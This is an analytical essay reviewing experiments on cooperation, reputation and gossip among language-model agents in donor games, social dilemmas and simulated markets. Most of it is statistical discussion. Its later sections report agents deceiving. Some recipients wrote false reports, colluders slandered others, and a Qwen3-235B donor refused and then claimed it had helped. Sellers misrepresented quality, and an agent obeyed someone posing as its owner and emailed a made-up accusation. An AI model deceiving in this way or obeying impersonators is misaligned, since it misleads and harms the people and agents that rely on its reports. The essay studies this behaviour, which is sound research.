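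Nettle illustrates this with simulated populations of 1,000 singers whose songs become simpler over 20 generations. In the first version, singers with simple songs attract more learners. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random but slightly simplify what they hear. In the third, singers with complex songs attract more learners, but the learners simplify the songs enough to outweigh that advantage. The three trends look almost identical, so researchers cannot tell from a steady trend alone whether selection caused it, or even in which direction selection acted.

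The same reasoning can be adapted to the donor game, where half the agents survive. Let z̄ be the average share given in one generation and s̄ the average among those that will survive. In the next generation, newcomers give n̄ on average and the survivors give s̄′. The change in average giving is then

Δz̄ = (s̄ − z̄) + ½(n̄ − s̄) + ½(s̄′ − s̄).

The change in average giving from one generation to the next has three parts. The first is selection, the difference between the survivors' average and that of the whole population they came from. The second is the difference between what newcomers give and what the survivors they learned from gave in the previous generation. The third is the change in the survivors' own giving, which can occur without any change in their strategies because they now meet different partners. For example, suppose a population gives 50% on average and its survivors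 52%. If the next generation has equal numbers of newcomers, who give 56%, and survivors, who now give 53%, the average rises by 4.5 points. Selection accounts for 2 points, the newcomers for 2 and the change in the survivors' giving for 0.5.

Vallinder and Hughes report part of what this calculation needs, for the best run of each model:

| Model | Average change in giving per generation | Newcomers compared with survivors |
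|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% | Often more generous |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% | No pattern reported |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% | Often less generous |

The paper doesn't specify whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. Relative changes fit Claude's holdings better. Increasing the share by 4.35% of its previous value nine times takes a population from 54% to 79%, which would produce about 4,900 units. Increasing it by 4.35 percentage points each time would take it above 90% and produce far more than any Claude run achieved.

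There is some evidence of selection. Surviving agents had been more generous than those that dropped out in six of ten generations of the Claude run, compared with two generations of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect as quite weak. Six out of ten could easily be chance, since a fair coin flipped ten times lands heads at least six times in 38% of cases. Vallinder and Hughes also picked the run with the highest final holdings for each model, so the figures may overstate how much cooperation tended to grow across all five runs.

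The comparison of newcomers with survivors suggests that biased rewriting also contributed. But a newcomer's gifts depend on its partners as well as its strategy, and a newcomer among generous agents will give more under almost any of the strategies above. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect, and write that doing so would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

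A more generous starting point does not explain the trend either, since Claude's first gifts were only a little larger than Gemini's. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Vallinder recalls that GPT-4o agents cooperated much more when assigned cooperative personalities, but their giving did not keep increasing over the generations.

Newcomers can also reason when they rewrite the advice. They know the aim of the game and see the survivors' scores, so a Claude agent may give more because it has concluded that generosity leads to higher scores. It may equally give more because it was asked to modify the advice and did so by making it longer and kinder.

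One way to rule out biased rewriting is to prevent agents from rewriting strategies. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that imitates a more successful one copies its base model or its attitude, then draws a strategy from an existing set for the resulting combination of model and attitude. Small changes in wording therefore cannot build up from one generation to the next, but strategies also cannot gradually improve.

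### A neutral condition

Another approach keeps the rewriting but removes the selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does this with computer programs that a language model repeatedly rewrites, so any trend must come from the model's tendencies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents and cites the uncertainty in Vallinder and Hughes's results as a reason.

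Their twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds instead of playing the donor game. The agents differ only in their system prompts. When one drops out, the model creates a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the others. Neither the agents nor the model doing the rewriting has information about how the market works or how well any agent has done, so they cannot plan for it.

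Pilgrim and colleagues compared three conditions, running each ten times. In the accuracy market, agents earned 100 currency units per answer and paid a fine of 500 if it was wrong. In the token market, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. In both markets, bankrupt agents were replaced by descendants of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral condition had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents dropped out, and descendants of randomly chosen agents replaced them.

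| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the accuracy market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it. The neutral rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.117), but they conclude that they cannot rule out some bias in the rewriting. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market than in the neutral condition, so selection did contribute to the market's rise.

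The neutral condition probably overstates how much rewriting contributed to the accuracy market. About 48 agents dropped out of each neutral run, compared with about 19 in each accuracy-market run, so the model had many more opportunities to change the neutral prompts.

Accuracy tended to rise in the neutral condition but dropped to 10% in the token market, where selection worked against whatever bias there was, much as in Nettle's example of opposing forces. The market did not penalise correct answers directly, but it selected for short answers, and agents that wrote less made more mistakes.

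The agents' ancestry is further evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition.

Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception is the increase in tokens in the accuracy market, where the final figure did not differ significantly from the neutral one. If they had compared only the first and last rounds of each market, they would have attributed all four changes to selection.

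These results come from a newer model doing arithmetic, so we can't use them to estimate how much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's generosity came from rewriting. But they show that an increase like the one Vallinder and Hughes observed needs a comparison without selection. In the donor game, the program could choose the six survivors at random and leave everything else unchanged. If giving rose just as fast, selection would not be needed to explain the increase. Hiding the survivors' scores from newcomers in some of those runs would also help separate a habit of rewriting from a judgement about which strategies score well.

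### An unknown last round

Vallinder and Hughes state that their agents don't know how many rounds there will be. The prompts give the number of the current round and mention a final round but don't specify when the game ends, so an agent can't reason backwards from the last round. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless class this experiment as a game with a known last round, in which self-interested agents would always refuse to donate.

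Some agents evidently tried to plan for the end anyway. One Claude strategy was to raise its percentages every three rounds until round 15 and then lower them, although the game stopped at round 12. The tenth-generation strategy described earlier would have added 7 points to its gifts in the last 14% of the rounds, but the agent that wrote it could not tell which rounds those were. A self-interested agent would instead give less near the end.

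An agent that does not know how long the game will last can use the probability of another round as its discount factor γ. In this game the benefit is twice the cost, so the condition γ ≥ c/b requires a probability of at least one half. An agent could reasonably believe this for most of the game. The condition is only a rough guide here because it assumes that gifts have a fixed size and that partners never forgive a refusal.

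Selection could still favor strategies that exploit the game's fixed length, even if no agent knows that length. Suppose everyone gives half in every round, except that one agent follows a strategy of giving nothing in round 12. It is the final donor in one of its two games, where it keeps 422 units instead of 211. Its average score rises from 394 to 499, and it survives. Over enough generations, refusal in round 12 should spread, then refusal in round 11, and so on. With only 54 newcomers in each run, such a strategy may never have appeared, so ten generations of rising cooperation do not establish that cooperation would last for a hundred.

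### Survival by rank

The survival rule gives agents another reason to refuse. Exactly six of the twelve survive, whether the average holding is 10 units or 10,000, so a gift makes the donor poorer and one of its rivals richer. Nathan Labenz, the interview's host, points out that this is a good reason for an agent not to give unless it is confident of getting something back.

Both theory and experiments support the objection. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) shows mathematically that small populations and local competition can favour extreme selfishness, because individuals then benefit directly from harming others. In *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (2006), people playing a prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes cooperated less when they competed with a relatively local group.

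A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. An agent that gives one unit loses 1 and adds 2 to the combined holdings of the other eleven, an average of 2/11 each, so it falls behind the average rival by 13/11, or about 1.18 units. When another agent later gives it a unit, it gains 2 while its rivals lose an average of 1/11, so it moves ahead by 23/11, or about 2.09 units. The benefit-to-cost ratio therefore drops from 2 to 23/13, or about 1.77, and the required discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.57. Competition for six places makes reciprocity less attractive but doesn't rule it out. The effect would be greater in a smaller population, or for two agents competing for the last place.

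Under this rule, if every agent becomes equally more generous, all of them get richer, but their ranks stay the same and none is more likely to survive. Generosity gives agents an advantage only if it attracts more in extra donations than they give away. The tenth-generation Claude strategy rewards extra generosity poorly, since it gives the same maximum reward to an agent that gave 64% as to one that gave 89%. This makes biased rewriting a more plausible source of at least part of Claude's increase.

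All three models had the same instructions, so survival by rank cannot by itself explain why they differed, but they may have weighed the instructions differently. An agent that tries to accumulate units has more reason to give than one that mainly wants to finish in the top half. GPT-4o's low gifts could therefore reflect a more competitive reading of the task as well as a failure to see the benefits of cooperation. In the interview, Vallinder suggests studying selection between groups, in which more cooperative groups tend to do better. An agent's gifts within its own group would then improve the group's chances, even if they helped a rival in it.

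## How much history the record should contain

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether the second-order information in the trace mattered by repeating their experiment with a trace of one step instead of three, so donors saw only the recipient's own last gift. Claude's cooperation still grew, but by less, and the growth seen in some Gemini runs disappeared.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest two reasons why losing the other two gifts might matter. Donors could have used them to excuse a recipient that had given little to an ungenerous partner. They could also have used them to estimate how generous the population was, and set their own gifts accordingly.

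The Claude strategies in the paper fit the second reason better, though not perfectly. Three examples from the tenth generation put 76%, 85% and 90% of the weight on the recipient's own last gift. The first, described earlier, favours recipients whose partners were generous, which is the opposite of excusing justified refusal. The strategy with the 90% weight adjusts for recipients whose gift differs from the weighted average by more than 10%. If that means percentage points, the adjustment can never apply, because the recipient's gift makes up 90% of the average and so can't differ from it by more than 10 points.

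The remaining strategy adds 8 points if the gifts in the trace are rising and subtracts 8 if they are falling. If the model judged the trend from the last two gifts, a recipient that gave 30% would receive about 11 points more when its partner had given 10% than when its partner had given 80%. This comes close to excusing justified refusal. But the strategy also adds 5 points when all three gifts were above 60%, which rewards a recipient for others' generosity.

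Replacing the second and third gifts with gifts made by randomly chosen agents would help separate the two explanations. Donors would still learn how generous the population was but could not tell whether a small gift was justified.

The effect is also uncertain. Claude's original average comes mostly from the three successful runs, so one fewer success would lower it by roughly a third, even if agents used the trace in the same way.

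Vallinder and Hughes did not try longer traces. They write that a donor would ideally see everything the recipient had done, along with all the other agents' dealings, but in informal trials their models could not use that much information.

### Longer records in four games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave longer records to six mostly newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models. The models played four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates.

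| Game | What players decide | What raises the average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each of two players can pay 1 point to give the other 2 | Each decision to pay |
| Public goods game | Each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally | Each contribution |
| Traveler's dilemma | Each of two players claims 2 to 5 points. Both get the lower claim, and the higher claimant also pays the lower one 2 points | A rise in the lower claim |
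| Trust game | An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a trustee, who decides whether to share the returns | Each decision to invest |

This prisoner's dilemma is the donor game with each player acting as donor and recipient at once. The cost is 1 and the benefit is 2, the same ratio as in the main version of Vallinder and Hughes's game.

Tewolde and colleagues measure cooperation by the average payoff, rescaled so that 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, this score equals the share of cooperative choices. In the trust game, it equals the share of investors who invest, because the trustee's decision only divides a fixed sum. The score is stricter in the traveler's dilemma, where one low claim reduces it however much the other player claimed.

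In the reputation games, agents running on different models play together, and each gets a random partner every round. An own-history record lists the partner's matches over the last k rounds (k = 3). A nested record adds the earlier matches of the agents that the partner met, and of the agents that those agents had met. The prompt also includes the recent matches of the agent reading the record.

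The pairing does not rule out direct reciprocity. In Tewolde and colleagues' example prompt, an agent is about to play the same partner it met in the previous round.

Tewolde and colleagues give the actions neutral labels in the prompts, leave out the names of the games and tell agents to maximise their own points. They also tell agents that there is an 80% chance of another round. Every game actually lasts 15 rounds, and they weight each round by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. They ran each combination three times.

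Self-interested agents could cooperate under these conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 point by defecting. Suppose its partners then refuse to cooperate with it for the three rounds in which its defection stays on the record. It loses 1 point in each of those rounds, and after allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 1.95.

In theory, nested records should have an advantage, because agents can use them to recognise justified refusal. Tewolde and colleagues prove that nested records can support cooperation with credible punishments, but their proof requires an unlimited history. For limited windows, they prove the same weaker result for both kinds of record, in which the threats need not be credible. The experiment therefore did not test nested records under the conditions in which the theory favours them.

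### What the longer records achieved

Own-history records raised the average score from 0.072 to 0.321, while nested records raised it only to 0.227. The average was 0.587 when agents played the same partner repeatedly, 0.695 when a mediator chose for the agents that delegated to it, and 0.801 when agents had contracts to pay one another depending on their actions.

| Game | No mechanism | Own-history record | Nested record | Same partner throughout |
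|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.321 | 0.227 | 0.587 |

Nested records did worse than own-history records in all four games, but about two-thirds of the gap comes from the trust game. In that game, investors invested 67% of the time with own-history records and 43% with nested ones. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma are small enough to be chance, and in the traveler's dilemma neither kind of record did better than no record.

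All six models earned less on average with nested records. This is weaker support than it seems, because the models played one another, and when some cooperated less, the others earned less too. A model's earnings are also a poor measure of its own cooperation. Qwen3-30B earned the most with both kinds of record, partly because it earned a lot in the public goods game, where a player always earns more by keeping a point than by contributing it. With nested records, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 0.947 points per round in that game, less than the 1 point it would have earned if no one had contributed.

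Records of either kind supported much less cooperation than keeping the same partner did. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. But that experiment studied people who had received help and then helped someone else, rather than people who reward a good record. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that free riders may escape punishment more easily when partners keep changing, and that a few of them can spoil cooperation for the whole population.

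### How models treated cooperative partners

As expected, models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Image scoring would never produce this result, because helping raises an agent's score. However, all the agents start together, so partners lack a history only in the first round. The finding may therefore reflect a difference between the first round and later ones, rather than a preference for unknown partners. By the second round, an agent may have lost points to a defector, and its prompt includes that loss. It could then become less cooperative towards everyone, a negative form of upstream reciprocity. Adding newcomers halfway through a game would show how agents treat known and unknown partners in the same round.

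The first round also affected what later records contained. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in that round. Agents' early records therefore contained many defections, and later partners had little good conduct to reward. That may be one reason records had so little effect in these two games.

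Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons that models gave for their decisions. In the reputation games, models cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their explanations. Reciprocity did not come up, though models occasionally mentioned it when they had a constant partner. These explanations may not reveal what caused the models' choices, but they are consistent with models using records mainly to avoid being exploited.

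### Shorter windows and shorter games

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the window and the chance of another round, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. They report more cooperation with shorter windows and with lower chances of another round. The table gives the share of cooperative choices, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily.

| Window | Chance of another round | Own-history record | Nested record |
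|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 80% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 rounds | 80% | 41% | 36% |
| 4 rounds | 80% | 42% | 41% |
| 3 rounds | 70% | 54% | 47% |
| 3 rounds | 90% | 32% | 41% |
| Average | | 44% | 44% |

Neither trend is consistent. Cooperation was no lower with a four-round window than with a three-round one, and with nested records it was higher when the chance of continuing was 90% than when it was 80%. Nested records did better than own-history records in two of the five settings, and the two averages are the same. So there is no clear sign that second-order information did harm in the prisoner's dilemma.

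Some of the variation is probably chance. With nested records, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.89 points per round with a two-round window, 1.09 with three rounds and 1.80 with four. There is no obvious reason why a model should do worse with three rounds of history than with either two or four. More likely, a few early defections spread through some populations and not others. The standard setting of three rounds and 80% also produced the lowest score of the five when partners stayed the same, so comparisons with it may exaggerate the benefit of shorter windows.

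The scoring method may partly explain why scores were higher when the chance of continuing was lower, even though a shorter expected future gives agents less reason to protect their reputations. The first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of continuing is 70%, but little more than 10% when it is 90%. If agents cooperate most in the first round, before anyone has a history, a lower chance of continuing raises the score even if they act the same way in each round under both settings. With a constant partner, cooperation hardly depended on the chance of continuing, which would make sense if cooperation did not decline much after the first round.

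*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines window length on a larger scale, although it concerns direct reciprocity. It tested seven models in the same four kinds of game, with copies of each model playing each other for up to 500 rounds and windows of 0 to 80 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the window grew, typically after peaking at five rounds or fewer. In the trust game, for example, Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51% of the time with a two-round window and 10% with an 80-round one. To separate the length of the history from its content, the study kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, this raised cooperation from 7% to 97% for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from 3% to 36% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from 35% to 45% for Mistral-7B. Length alone therefore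 cannot explain the decline. A long window seems to reduce cooperation largely by keeping old defections in view. The models are not necessarily misreading their histories, since an agent whose partner has apparently cooperated for 78 rounds has good reason to cooperate too.

### Why second-order information helped in only one experiment

Vallinder and Hughes found that second-order information helped cooperation grow, while Tewolde and colleagues found less cooperation with it. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways.

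| | Vallinder and Hughes | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller record | The partner's last gift | The partner's last three matches |
| Larger record | Adds one gift by each of two other agents | Adds earlier matches of the partner's partners, and of the agents they had met |
| Population | One model | Six models |
| Strategies | Inherited and rewritten over ten generations | None supplied |
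| Outcome | Change in holdings over the generations | Average payoff over 15 rounds |

The smaller records held different amounts of information. A donor with a one-step trace knows a single fact, so learning about two more gifts triples what it knows. An agent with an own-history record already knows how its partner behaved in three matches, and may gain much less from learning about other agents.

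The wording also differed. The full trace in the donor game is three short sentences. In the prisoner's dilemma example that Tewolde and colleagues print, the nested histories take 14 lines, seven for the reader and seven for its partner. A match is listed again each time it forms part of another agent's past, so the 14 lines describe only six different matches. In this format, a window of k rounds needs 2^k − 1 lines per agent, so two agents with a four-round window need 30 lines. Listing only the two agents' own matches over three rounds would take six lines.

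Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that how they wrote the history, rather than the information in it, may have reduced cooperation. However, the number of lines was probably not the main problem, because a four-round nested record did slightly better than a three-round one.

The mix of models could affect how useful the extra information is. Two gifts by other agents are a reasonable guide to what the next donor will do when all agents use the same model and have related strategies, but a few such actions are a poorer guide in a population of six models. Agents running on different models may also judge the same conduct differently, and the theory suggests that second-order rules are especially vulnerable to this disagreement.

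The donor-game agents also had the advantage of writing their strategies knowing what the trace would contain, and later generations could build on rules that had worked. Tewolde and colleagues' agents had to interpret each record without such a strategy. The trace-length test also measured growth over generations, so it does not show that second-order information helped in the first generation.

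Selection could matter in the other games too. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-earning models became more common, the score for repeated play rose from 0.587 to 0.992. They could not run the same simulation for the reputation games, because it requires payoffs for separate pairings of models. Their results therefore do not show whether either kind of record would do better under selection.

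The experiments also used models of different ages, but GPT-4o was used in both, and its behaviour depended heavily on the game. It gave the least of the three models in the donor game. Among Tewolde and colleagues' six models, it was the only one that still cooperated about half the time with no mechanism, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of its decisions. Different games could therefore produce conflicting results even with identical models.

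Changing one of these features at a time would help identify the cause. Experimenters could test the wording by presenting the nested history as a plain list in which each match appears once, and test the effect of mixing models by running the same games with copies of a single model.

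## Public gossip as a shared record

A program compiled the traces and match histories described so far, but ALIGN's agents write their public log themselves. An agent may therefore have a stake in what it reports. Only the recipient witnesses a donor's choice, so an agent that refuses to help a known defector depends on that defector to explain why.

### How an encounter works

ALIGN gives agents three roles. The actor makes a choice that affects its partner. The witness sees the choice and writes about it. The audience, which is everyone else, learns about it only from the witness's message. In the donation game, the donor is the actor and the recipient is the witness. An encounter has four steps:

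1. The program sends the donor the rules, both agents' current holdings, the donor's private history and every public message so far. It also warns the donor that the recipient will publish a report.
2. The donor helps or refuses, and writes a short justification.
3. The recipient learns the donor's choice, picks a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes its message.
4. The program adds the message to the public log. Both agents store what they saw and earned, along with a reflection on how to do better.

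The prompts describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, but don't tell it to cooperate or track reputations. Every recipient must write a message that everyone can read. Messages don't directly change anyone's payoff, so they can affect payoffs only if later donors act on them. In RepuNet, Ren and colleagues instead let each agent decide whether to gossip and choose a single listener.

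Zhu and colleagues included the tones because a bare report of an action does not show whether the community disapproves of it. Harsh criticism suggests that other agents may refuse to help the donor later, so donors have a reason to avoid being criticised. Messages can also repeat earlier reports. One recipient running on DeepSeek-V3.1 criticised an agent called Max for "repeated defection". No pair meets twice, so the recipient had seen Max refuse only once. Agents could spread a false report in the same way.

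With nine agents and 36 encounters, each agent is a donor four times, so its record contains at most four first-hand reports.

### Four games with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN in four games, using eight models released in 2024 and 2025. They ran each model five times per game.

| Game | What agents decide | Who writes about whom |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game | A donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 5 | The recipient about the donor |
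| Two-way donation game | Both agents decide at once whether to pay 1 to give the other 5 | Each about the other |
| Investment game | An investor sends part of its holdings, which triples, and the responder decides how much to return | Each about the other |
| Trading market | A seller chooses a quality, and a buyer chooses a product or declines | The buyer about the seller |

The comparison agents had the same decision-making prompts and private memories, but they had no public log and could not be reported on. Gossip raised the eight models' average cooperation rate in the donation game from 6% to 86%.

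Even the agents without gossip had a hidden record of who had helped, because a donor's prompt includes the recipient's holdings. Everyone starts with the same amount, helping takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 5, and nobody donates more than four times. A donor can therefore calculate exactly how often the recipient has helped. For example, an agent that is 8 units richer than at the start must have received help twice and given it twice. Agents without gossip nearly always refused to help anyway, so they probably did not work this out.

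Gossip also raised cooperation in the two-way game, from 12% to 65%. In the investment game, investors sent 29% of their holdings on average with gossip and 10% without it. But agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 invested nothing even with gossip.

The market has six sellers and six buyers. High quality costs the seller 1 to produce and low quality costs nothing. A customised product sells for 3 and a standard one for 1, which gives these payoffs:

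| Seller's choice | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standard |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Low quality | Seller 3, buyer 0 | Seller 1, buyer 1 |

A seller earns 1 more by choosing low quality, whatever the buyer orders. A buyer does better with a customised product only if the quality is high. Without reviews, sellers chose high quality 20% of the time and buyers ordered customised products 12% of the time. With reviews, these figures rose to 68% and 46%.

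Buyers earned more with reviews on all eight models, but sellers earned more on only four. Good reviews help a seller only if buyers respond by ordering the more expensive customised product. Kimi-K2's sellers chose high quality 99% of the time when buyers wrote reviews, but buyers ordered the customised product only 38% of the time, and the sellers' average earnings fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where every buyer and seller ran on GPT-4o. Buyers rated sellers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of writing a message. Sellers misrepresented quality when only these ratings restrained them, but did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit. They lost the deposit if a buyer paid to challenge the claim and it proved false.

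This result conflicts only partly with ALIGN's. In ALIGN's market, sellers running on the smaller GPT-4o Mini chose high quality just 13% of the time, even with written reviews. The two markets differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether written messages work better than ratings.

### Which parts of ALIGN matter

Zhu and colleagues changed one part of ALIGN at a time in the donation game. The table gives the average cooperation rate across the eight models and the rate for the least cooperative one.

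| Version | Average | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Full ALIGN | 86% | 60% |
| No explanation of equilibrium | 83% | 46% |
| Signals of 0 or 1, with an agreed meaning | 77% | 36% |
| No reflection memory | 74% | 0% |
| Signals of 0 or 1, without an agreed meaning | 43% | 3% |
| No gossip | 6% | 0% |

Apart from removing gossip altogether, the most harmful change was replacing messages with signals that had no agreed meaning. Recipients could post only a 0 or a 1. OpenAI's o4-mini helped in 99% of decisions when the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 was a warning, but in 20% without that explanation.

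In one encounter without the explanation, an o4-mini donor refused to help because nothing guaranteed that a good signal would bring any reward. The recipient, which ran on the same model, then posted a 0 to mark the refusal. The recipient used the obvious code, but the donor had not counted on other agents to understand and act on it, which is the problem of expectations that the theory leaves open.

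Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace written gossip, but their evidence for this is weaker. When the signals had an agreed meaning, four models cooperated 13 to 33 percentage points less than with written messages, while the other four cooperated as much or slightly more. Each model had only five runs, so each of the four drops could be due to chance.

Messages may help mainly because words of praise and criticism already have a shared meaning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation may depend partly on what models learned in training about reputation, politeness and punishment. Their experiments therefore don't show that agents could develop such shared meanings by themselves.

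Without the reflection memory, which held their private notes, agents had only their current situation and the public message log. Kimi-K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B stopped helping altogether. The other six models helped in 97% to 100% of decisions, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rose from 60% to 98%. For most models, the public log was enough to sustain cooperation.

In the main experiments, the prompt also explained how to look for an equilibrium by checking whether changing a single move would increase an agent's total payoff. Removing this explanation barely changed the average, but individual models moved in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 60% to 91%, while Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick fell from 94% to 58%.

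Zhu and colleagues report no significant effect on cooperation. That describes the average fairly, but in the two-way game Kimi-K2's cooperation dropped from 70% to 14%, which is unlikely to be chance. The prompts without the explanation also gave agents a strong hint of the theory, because they still told agents to ask themselves whether deviating would improve their payoff.

### Whether agents respond to the value of a reputation

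Changing the discount factor tests why agents help, because it changes the value of a good reputation but not the gossip. The threshold discount factor for cooperation in this game is 0.2.

| Discount factor in the prompt | Average over eight models | o4-mini | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 98% | 99% |

o4-mini behaved much as the theory suggests for agents that cooperate whenever it benefits them. GPT-4o Mini helped almost every time at all three settings, so the future value of its reputation cannot explain its cooperation.

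Some agents worked out the values. At a discount factor of 0.5, a donor running on the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 put the value of cooperating at about 2 and the value of refusing at about −0.333. The formula from the theory also gives 2:

(0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.5²) = 2.

The other figure is the value of refusing once and then helping in every later turn without ever receiving help again:

−0.5²/(1 − 0.5²) = −0.333.

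Refusing forever would be worth 0, which is still less than 2. The model may not have helped for the reason it wrote down, but the calculation is correct for the comparison it makes.

A known ending reduced helping more than a low discount factor did. When the prompt stated that the game would last exactly 36 rounds, six of the eight models helped in 2% of decisions or fewer, even with gossip.

### False reports

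Some recipients wrote false reports without being told to. After a donor called Jack refused to help, a recipient running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised him for cooperating. In another game, Jack helped, but a recipient running on Qwen3-235B reported that he had defected and urged others to withhold help from him. Such messages were occasional, and cooperation in the main experiments stayed high despite them.

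Zhu and colleagues also introduced agents designed to misbehave, including a greedy agent that always refused to help and never wrote a message. Other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated in the log. No pair meets twice, so they can't have been responding to their own past dealings with it, and the log probably explains the decline.

However, the greedy agent's silence made this an easier test. It was the only witness when a donor refused to help it, so the donor received no bad report. If a defector complained about every refusal, donors would face the scoring dilemma, in which punishing a bad agent damages the punisher's own reputation.

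A harder test used two colluders that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. On most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. This comparison doesn't measure how much the regular agents lost because of the slander, since they could earn less than before and still finish ahead. If the usual pairing rule applied, the colluders met only once, with one of them as donor, so they could publish only one message of praise between them. In that case, the test was mostly about slander.

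Zhu and colleagues attribute the agents' resistance to their habit of checking public reports against their own experience. But an agent has no experience of a partner it is meeting for the first time, so it cannot check a report about that partner directly and can only judge the report's author. For example, an agent that helped a colluder and then read the colluder's report that the agent had refused would know that the colluder lies, and could discount its other messages. Agents that have not met the colluder have less evidence. They could compare its reports with those of other witnesses, or calculate from a partner's holdings how often that partner has helped.

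The defence failed more clearly when donors could also report on themselves. Recipients still published their own reports, but average cooperation dropped from 86% to 58%.

| Model | Decisions to help | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning version | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat version | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71% | 90% |
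| Kimi-K2 | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 36% |

LLaMA 4 Maverick's two figures are the same, as they would be if its agents claimed to have helped every time. One Qwen3-235B donor expected the recipient to report its refusal truthfully, but reasoned that later donors would not know which of the two reports to believe. It therefore refused and claimed to have helped. But Qwen3-235B's agents all refused one another and earned nothing. Being able to deny a refusal may therefore have undermined cooperation by making a bad report seem less damaging, even if no reader believed the denial.

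### Gossip outside the experiments

ALIGN requires a message after every encounter. Without such a requirement, agents seem to gossip much less than people do. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) compared Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, with PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people. They defined gossip as praise or criticism of someone not taking part in the conversation. Gossip was 2.6 to 6 times rarer on Moltbook, depending on whether they counted automated posts.

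Agents also disputed gossip less often than humans did. Among threads with at least one relevant reply, someone challenged the original judgement in 21% of agent threads and 65% of human ones. Once a reply had agreed with the judgement, nobody challenged it later in 84% of agent threads, compared with 45% of human threads. The difference remained when Hua and colleagues compared threads of similar length.

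They did not check whether the judgements were true, so some of the agreement may have been justified. The forums also differ in language and subject matter. Still, the pattern suggests a false accusation could easily go unanswered. Agents can also spread false accusations on request. In a test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone posing as an agent's owner persuaded it to email a made-up accusation about a person to its entire mailing list.

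### How far gossip should spread

A message in ALIGN reaches every agent. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) varied how far opinions spread, but their agents are small neural networks rather than language models. These agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They exchange numbers instead of messages, and Wu and Silva assume that they share their opinions honestly.

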